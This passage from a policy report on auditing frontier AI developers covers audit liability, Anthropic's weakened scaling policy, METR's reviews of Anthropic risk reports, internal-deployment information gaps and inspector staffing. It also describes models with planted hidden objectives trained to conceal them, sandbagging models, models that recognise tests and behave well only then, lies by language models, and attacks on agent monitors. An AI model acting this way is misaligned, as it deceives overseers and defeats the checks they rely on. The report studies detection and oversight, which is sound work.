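A legislature can decide how much weight a favourable audit carries in a later lawsuit. It can make the audit a complete defence, presume that an audited company took proper care unless the victim proves otherwise, or let the court weigh the audit with the other evidence. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have let a certified developer use its certification as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under the law that Newsom signed, according to Mondaq, an audit may help a company limit its liability.

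In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A developer could point to an independent verification organization that had examined its safeguards and found them sound. This would help, but a company can meet its industry's usual standard and still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm partly because the boats lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

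The victim's lawyers would also ask what the auditor had examined. An audit of protections against bioweapons is little help in judging a company whose model hacked a hospital, and the company may have altered the model since the audit. An unfavourable audit could help the victim. If the auditor had reported a weakness in March and the company had not fixed it before an accident in August, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness. The underlying standard matters more as courts give audits more weight, because a company that met a weak standard could face both lighter duties and a smaller risk of paying damages.

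### Passing by weakening the framework

The main objection to audits like those in Illinois is that a developer can pass by rewriting its own rules. If Larkspur expects its next model to score 46, it can raise its limit from 40 to 50 before the test, and an auditor would then find full compliance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, is a good test of this objection. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional commitment, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including the company's abandonment of unilateral commitments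 to slow down or stop.

If Anthropic had continued to develop a model without adequate safeguards in both January and March of that year, an auditor checking the company against its own policy would have had to report a serious breach in January. In March, she could have certified the same conduct as compliant if Anthropic had no significant lead. The objection is therefore right about audits that check a company against its own policy.

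Anthropic may have had reasons for changing the policy other than to excuse something it had done. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company could reasonably argue that pausing on its own would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. But an auditor who checks only for compliance would not assess whether that argument is sound.

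Calvin also complains that Anthropic supplemented the policy with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility too. This matters for compulsory audits because an Illinois auditor will check the framework the company publishes to comply with the Act. A developer could keep its most demanding promises in another document that the auditor has no duty to enforce. Lying about those promises could still be illegal, since the ban on false statements covers how the developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

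Defenders of self-written frameworks can reply that the public will notice if a developer lowers its standards, because Illinois will require the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's rewrite partly supports this reply. Critics noticed the lost commitment and Amodei answered them in public, but he did not restore it. The Illinois Act doesn't say what makes a justification good enough, so an auditor may need only to confirm that the company published one.

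Technical changes are also harder to spot than a dropped promise to pause. According to Anthropic's August risk report, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Most readers would struggle to tell which of two technical definitions is more demanding.

Alternatively, someone other than the developer could set the standard. Under California's recommendations, the state would do this. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' frameworks are adequate. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. A developer could then lobby for a lower standard but could not lower it on its own. Outside standards may also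 go out of date faster than officials can revise them.

As a smaller remedy, a legislature could let companies keep writing their own frameworks but require the auditor of any company that changed its framework during the year to judge its conduct against both versions and report where the conclusions differed. The company could still weaken its rules, but readers would learn which of its actions the old rules would have forbidden.

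### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also assess whether a company's argument for safety is sound, regardless of whether the company followed its rules. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports. The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy that made these reports a central part of the policy also removed the commitment to pause.

METR's first review of 2026, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions by a model against the people and systems it works for. The review drew on an unredacted version of the report and other materials that Anthropic had shared. METR thought that Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly on the whole, though more analysis would help in some places. It reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one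 received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

Later that month METR published the results of a more practical exercise. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading the company's account of its monitoring would probably not have revealed them, so an auditor who wants reasonable assurance about a safeguard will usually have to test it.

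The May review was harsher. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR received additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It objected that an internal survey on the use of the model, which formed part of the evidence, had too few respondents and coarse, poorly framed questions of a kind that people are bad at answering accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, long before automating it completely.

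METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic's assurance was probably correct, but the company published it without good enough grounds. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had carried out and published an assessment could have missed the lack of grounds.

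After METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic planned changes to it. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took the planned changes into account and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR published both versions of its review and advised people to read the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it. Publishing both is good practice for auditors generally, because a company that can fix its report before anyone sees the criticism may look more careful than it was.

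Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised the estimated risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. In a financial auditor's terms, the review was closer to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance.

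The November review went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. In its public report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

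From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A regulator would struggle to treat the public wording as a false statement, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's best estimate supported it. But the wording left out an important doubt, and only someone who had read the private version could know that.

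In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the team concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The estimate was 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other plausible assumptions. These figures are too uncertain to prove that Anthropic's statement about its July models was wrong, and they describe a later period.

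Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The concern about helping other companies speed up is serious, but it also means that the evidence most relevant to the danger may be the hardest to publish.

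The review did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought it had. Days later, Anthropic published the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and again did not declare that it had reached the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz found this impossible to reconcile with METR's figures, although he noted that METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of fairly similar ability. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. METR can dispute that analysis in public, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

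## What can a developer know that an inspector cannot see?

METR could read Anthropic's doubts about how far AI was speeding up its research because Anthropic had written them down and shared the private version of its report. But much of what a developer knows appears in no report. An inspector can learn what a model does by testing it, but she must read records and talk to people to learn how staff use the model and why managers approved it. How far she must look inside the model depends on what she wants to find out, and especially on whether she trusts the company's answers.

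### Five parts of the information gap

When a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it regardless of what the company reports, because customers complain, researchers test it and competitors compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a model used only in-house produces none of these signals. An inspector therefore has to find out from the company which in-house models exist, what they can do, how the company trained them, how staff use them and how managers made the important decisions.

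Even listing the models is difficult. A company may train an in-house model further on its own code every few days, or copy it into variants for different teams, and no release date marks the changes, so a list drawn up in January may describe little of what is running in March. The list also depends on which models count as internal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can also use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps* counts only models that a company keeps to itself. An inspector who used that narrower definition could miss a public model that staff had allowed to launch training runs.

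An in-house model may have different abilities from the related public model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let them read and change internal code. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how in-house models score on public tests relevant to automating AI research, after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also want developers to report what share of their internal computing goes to running these models, because a model can often do more with more computing power.

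Some facts about training are missing because nobody recorded them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. An inspector who asks why engineers removed certain data may find that the company no longer knows.

The same model can be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another, depending on how staff use it. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking whether models usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Decisions are even harder to see from outside. At Larkspur, the invented company that re-marked a failed safety test, the inspector would need to know whether the committee that approved the release had seen the original score of 46.

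### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists divide such gaps into hidden information, where one side knows a fact that the other doesn't, and hidden action, where one side does something that the other can't observe. An insurer faces both. It doesn't know how healthy an applicant is, so it asks for a medical examination and cancels the policy if the applicant lied. It also can't watch how a customer drives, so it may fit a recording device in the car or make the customer pay part of any claim.

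The distinction between hidden information and hidden action helps a regulator choose between site visits, records, reports and compliance assurances. The regulator can reduce hidden information by requiring the company to report the fact or by testing for it. To address hidden action, it needs a way to watch the conduct or reconstruct it later. For example, a company's truthful report on a model's abilities in March doesn't show what its staff will let the model do in April.

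| What the inspector wants to know | Kind of gap | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Which models exist in the company | Hidden information | Compulsory reports, checked against computing logs |
| What the models can do | Hidden information | Tests with direct access to the models |
| How the company trained them | Hidden action in the past | Training logs and data |
| How staff use them | Hidden action that continues | Usage logs, long visits, conversations with staff |
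| How managers took decisions | Hidden action, mostly in the past | Minutes and interviews |

A compliance assurance helps a little with every row, because a signatory who may be punished for a false statement has a reason to check before signing. But the economists' distinction assumes that the company knows the facts, and developers often don't know what their own models can do. For eleven months, Anthropic didn't know about the gap in its filters, so a duty to disclose would not have revealed it, though an outsider's test might have.

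### A regulator that must know before it can ask

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, then demands documents, then checks compliance. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes how this order can fail for in-house models. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power the company used in training, what the model can do or how staff use it, but the regulator may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

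The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. Developers of advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. A company could therefore run a powerful model in-house for years, in breach of the duty to cooperate, and officials would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

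This circle is less of a problem with today's leading developers, which are well known because they advertise their models. It could protect a newcomer that sold nothing, and such a company might also earn too little to have the heaviest duties under the American state laws. With the well-known companies, the difficulty is learning about particular models. New York's law makes large developers register with the state, which *Internal Deployment Gaps* welcomes as a partial solution, but the register lists companies and leaves out the systems they run in-house.

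Legislatures can let a regulator demand a developer's records to find out whether the law covers that developer. American courts have long allowed such demands. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), for instance, the Supreme Court let a labour official demand a newspaper publisher's records before anyone had settled whether the federal wage law covered the business. A statute can also require developers to report themselves, as the EU does for models that cross its computing threshold.

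Deciding what should trigger the duty is harder. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps* considers two replacements. The first is a trigger based on what the model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or works with reduced safeguards. This tracks danger well, but regulators would depend on the company's description. The second is a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run the model. Officials could check that more easily, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A computing threshold seems the better trigger for a first notice, because a notice is a small burden for the developer of a harmless model and lets the regulator ask for more detail.

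### The case against black-box audits

Once an inspector knows that a model exists, she has to decide how much of it she needs to see. The modern debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send questions and read the answers. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

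Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes while handling a particular input) and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, including training data, source code, documents and the company's own test results.

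One argument against black-box audits is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They have to guess which questions matter, and a company that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if a thief could take the model and leave the filter behind.

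With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal calculations to work out which small changes to an input will make it fail, instead of trying changes at random. She can train the model briefly on harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be gone comes back. She can also look for evidence that a fault is absent, which is very hard to get from answers alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of neutral answers.

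All this shows that deeper access lets an auditor use more methods, but not how much each kind of access improves an audit or whether the auditor could do as well by asking more questions.

### Measuring what access is worth

To measure this, Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks, which they call probes, as auditors. A probe's size stands for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

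| Task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer who reports the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

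The classifiers in the first two tasks were very simple models that took five numbers and gave a yes or no. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap, from 0 to 1, between the shares of two groups that received a yes. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs.

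In the second task, the developer cheated, much as a company might if an auditor submitted a loan application that its model would refuse and it sent back the model's answer to a similar application that it would accept. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, whatever their size or number of queries. Averaged over all sizes and numbers of queries, the probes' score rose by 0.08 when they were also given the model's raw numerical score, by another 0.06 when the last of the model's three internal layers was added, by almost nothing with the middle layer, and by 0.05 with the first. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe was given more than the final answer.

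These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left a lot of cheating undetected. But without any access, there was nothing to run extra queries on.

The third task used real language models. Researchers told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and the probe had to pick out the lies without seeing that instruction. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could make up for part of the missing access. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, compared with 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

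The results also differed among the four models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a legislature that based its access rules on Gemma might give auditors of another model too little access.

The 0.98 score makes the results for lies look better than they are. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the score was close to chance. More training data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of lies told on instruction. The researchers could also train the probes on replies they knew were lies, but an inspector looking for a deception that nobody has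 seen before has no such examples.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators also need time and information about the model. A statute that grants only "access to the model" may leave an auditor with two weeks and a few hundred queries.

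### Searching for something hidden

Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, who planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams of auditors to find it. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the training data may have helped more than the weights, and a company could show an auditor its training data without giving access to the model itself.

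*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a rather different result. It tested 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, that had also been trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat alone. Its best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools, which don't need access to those workings.

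Nearly all of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and a developer might welcome a finding that auditors can do without white-box access, though the researchers released the models so that others could check. The result probably reflects how well the agent used its tools more than what the internals contain, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use tools that had produced good evidence. The best black-box tool also requires more than ordinary chat access, since the auditor must be able to remove the usual division into user and assistant. On the models trained most thoroughly in concealment, the advantage of the best tools shrank or largely disappeared.

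Methods that look powerful in a laboratory may fail in a real audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques for examining the models' internals looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the contest, when they knew the answers. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the contest.

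A model that can recognise a test weakens the evidence further. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99 times in 100, and a dangerous one passes 10 times in 100. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about ten. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it, it might pass 95 times in 100. A pass would then multiply the odds by only 1.04, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

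*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes checking a model's activations for signs that it can distinguish a test from real use. If a probe can separate the two, the auditor should put less weight on the model's good behaviour, even if the model never acts on the difference. This check requires white-box access. An inspector could also read logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested.

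### Trade secrets and stolen models

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A visitor may learn about a new training run months before rivals do, or see where in its research the company uses AI. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Charnock and colleagues add that details of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get round them. They also worry that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel they had to speed up.

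Black-box access also carries these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. Companies accept that risk with every customer, and they know far less about most customers than they would about an auditor.

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to protect a developer's secrets during an audit. First, auditors can run their analyses on the company's servers, through software that returns results without letting them copy the weights. Every white-box technique they list works this way except copying the model, which an audit rarely needs. The software needs careful design because a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results, and someone has to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Second, auditors can work in secure rooms at the company. The International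 Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, which hold secrets at least as dangerous as a developer's. Third, contracts and laws can include penalties for auditors who leak.

These protections work well against theft, since the model and the documents stay in the building. They protect less against what an auditor remembers, because a valuable idea about training may fit in one sentence. A waiting period before an auditor can join a competitor would help. Casper and colleagues note that developers constantly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater danger to secrets than auditors are. But they admit that without outside legal backing, confidentiality terms might not bind auditors as firmly as they bind employees.

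Publication is a separate problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries or delayed figures and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Narrow redactions work similarly, though readers then have to trust the auditor, as they did when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. The need for secrecy therefore justifies limits on what an auditor may take away and publish, but it is a much weaker reason to limit what she may see on the company's premises.

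If a company shows a regulator how much its models do without supervision, the regulator may be alarmed. Charnock and colleagues concede that this worry has no remedy. It is a poor reason for secrecy, though, because the regulator's job is to find such things.

### What employees can add

Employees can tell a regulator what to ask for. The engineer who changed the marking rules at Larkspur could name the test and the date, and an inspector could then demand both sets of marks without searching through 2,000 tests. An employee could also reveal that a model exists, which may be the one fact a regulator needs before it can use its powers. *Internal Deployment Gaps* concludes that whistleblower protection is essential because whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

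California's SB 53 protects employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's investigation. In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps* found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Illinois, like California, protects whistleblowers.

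California's definition leaves out people who could know a great deal. A software engineer who isn't responsible for safety might see a colleague switch off a monitoring system, and SB 53 might not protect her if she reported it. Reports made through the anonymous channel go to the company itself, and if only four people attended a meeting, a detailed account of it will identify its source fairly quickly. A legislature could fix much of this by protecting everyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and letting them report directly to the regulator.

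An employee who reports a problem may have misunderstood what she saw or have a grievance against her manager, so an inspector should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Many employees will never come forward, because they must first notice the problem, realise that it may break the law and accept a risk to their careers that legal protection reduces but doesn't remove.

Whistleblowers may also become rarer as AI models take over more of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90 per cent of the company's code. If one model changes the training process and another reviews the change, there may be no human witness to protect as a whistleblower, and the inspector will depend on the logs.

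## How many inspectors are needed, and what must they know?

A large developer produces far more logs than one inspector can read. The number of inspectors a regulator needs depends on how rare violations are, how well its staff recognise them and how much of the testing it does itself. One estimate suggests that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds. In the summer of 2026, the EU unit that examines the most advanced models had about 40 people.

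### The workload

Suppose a developer holds 100,000 records of tests, approvals and alerts, and 20 of them show a violation. If an inspector reads 1,000 records chosen at random, she has a 99 per cent chance of missing any given violation and about an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of missing all 20. Her chance of finding at least one is therefore about 18 per cent. If she reads 10,000 records, that chance rises to about 88 per cent. At 50 records a day, the smaller sample takes her 20 days and the larger one 200, which is most of a working year.

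These figures hold only if she recognises every violation she reads. If she recognises only half, the large sample gives her a 64 per cent chance of finding one, and she would have to read 20,000 records to raise it back to 88 per cent. Therefore, in this example, a regulator with poorly trained inspectors needs twice as many inspectors.

She can save time by choosing records with warning signs. Suppose staff altered 2,000 of the records after filing them, and those include 15 of the 20 violations. She would find all 15 by reading the altered records, which would take 40 days, whereas a random sample of 2,000 would give her only a one in three chance of finding any violations. But she would miss the other five, and a random sample of 1,000 from the remaining records would have only a 5 per cent chance of including one. A company that learns what inspectors look for can also avoid the warning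 signs, for example by settling the wording of an awkward record before filing it.

An AI model could read all 100,000 records and pass the suspicious ones to an inspector. If it caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the other records, the inspector would have about 1,020 to read. If it wrongly flagged five in a hundred, she would have about 5,000 to read, which would take her 100 days. In both cases, more than 98 per cent of the records she read would be false alarms, and someone who has just dismissed fifty in a row may not read the next one properly.

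| Method | Records a person reads | Inspector-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 1,000 | 20 | 18% chance of finding at least one violation |
| Large random sample | 10,000 | 200 | 88% chance of finding at least one |
| Altered records only | 2,000 | 40 | 15 of the 20 |
| AI review, few false alarms | About 1,020 | About 20 | 18 of the 20 |
| AI review, many false alarms | About 5,000 | About 100 | 18 of the 20 |

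*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers AI review of code as a way to police an international halt to some AI research. Inspectors would have to confirm that every required review took place, that the model was competent enough to do it, that nobody could trick the model, and that the model was not sabotaging the review. A model that misunderstands one type of violation may miss every example of it, so an inspector who uses an AI reviewer should still read a random sample of the records it cleared.

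To convert inspector-days into staff numbers, suppose that a regulator oversees five developers and that each produces ten sets of records this size a year. Reviewing large random samples would take 10,000 inspector-days, or about 45 people working 220 days each. With an AI reviewer that raised few false alarms, five people could do it. These estimates cover only reading records, and inspectors also have to test models, interview staff and write reports that will survive a challenge in court.

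### Estimates from other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader estimate. It examines nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, including those for aviation, medical devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For most of these, it works out how many of the regulator's staff did audit work, divides that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplies the result by $25 billion, its figure for the size of the American advanced AI industry. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, had about 1,820 people doing audit work for a segment with $63 billion in revenue. At that ratio of 29 people per billion dollars, AI would need about 720.

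| Regime | Audit staff at the public body | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Securities ratings, telecoms devices, accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Under 30 in each |

Much of the variation in staff numbers comes from who does the auditing. In accounting, private firms audit companies and the public body mainly oversees the firms, so it needs few people. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. Stein and colleagues think that advanced AI may come to resemble aviation and nuclear power, because the possible harm is severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and a few companies dominate. They conclude that, if so, a public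 body in a jurisdiction like the United States will need hundreds of full-time audit staff. They propose that this body do the tests that require access to a model's internals, and supervise private firms that do most checks of management and many simpler tests.

The researchers also asked 11 experts from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit a single model. The experts estimated that checking how a company manages risk would take one or two people up to a month. Serious testing would take far more people. Within one to three years, each of four kinds of test, such as having weapons experts probe a model for dangerous knowledge, might need 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-months per model for all four. If five developers each released four major models a year, this testing would require roughly 70 to 670 full-time staff.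 This range is consistent with the estimate from other industries, but it is wide enough that many other estimates would be too.

Stein and colleagues call their capacity figures a first, simplistic attempt. They didn't measure whether any of the regimes works, so the figures reflect how many people regulators employ, which may be fewer than they need. Some counts also depend on guesses, such as that a department's staff is divided equally among its listed duties. The nuclear figure is scaled up from about 40 people in a market worth well under a billion dollars, so miscounting those people by a dozen would change the result by several hundred.

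Revenue is also a poor guide to the workload, as the paper acknowledges. The AI industry has grown far beyond $25 billion since 2024, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, still counts only about five frontier laboratories for the American government to assess. The number of models and the depth of the tests probably matter more than revenue.

### How many people do the work now

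The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to an official reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press reports from the days before the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 give slightly lower figures of 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*).

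A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together, the two units have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people starting work that summer, but these may be the existing staff of the safety unit, which is about the same size.

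Forkast reports that the office has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, so the two units have about two officials per provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The Commission has roughly met its original hiring target, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported in May 2024, but that target allowed for few people to examine the most dangerous models.

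The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no direct regulatory powers, says it has more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had lost staff and had no permanent leader.

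| Body | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, AI safety unit | 36 to just over 40, depending on the source | Mid-2026 |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units together | 71 | Mid-2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Undated |
| CAISSI, United States | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | July 2026 |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | October 2026 |
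| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | 6 planned | November 2026 |

The American state offices are harder to compare because they belong to agencies that mainly do other work, such as emergency management. An agency's total staff is therefore a poor guide to how many people there can read a training log.

An agency also needs the right mix of staff. Stein and colleagues reproduce Van Loo's 2019 comparison of the number of lawyers at American agencies with the number of staff who monitor companies. Monitors make up about nine in ten of the combined total at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the main bank regulators, but 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission. An attorney general's office, which is mostly lawyers, can punish a violation once someone has found it but would struggle to find one in a developer's files.

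### Inspectors who work on site

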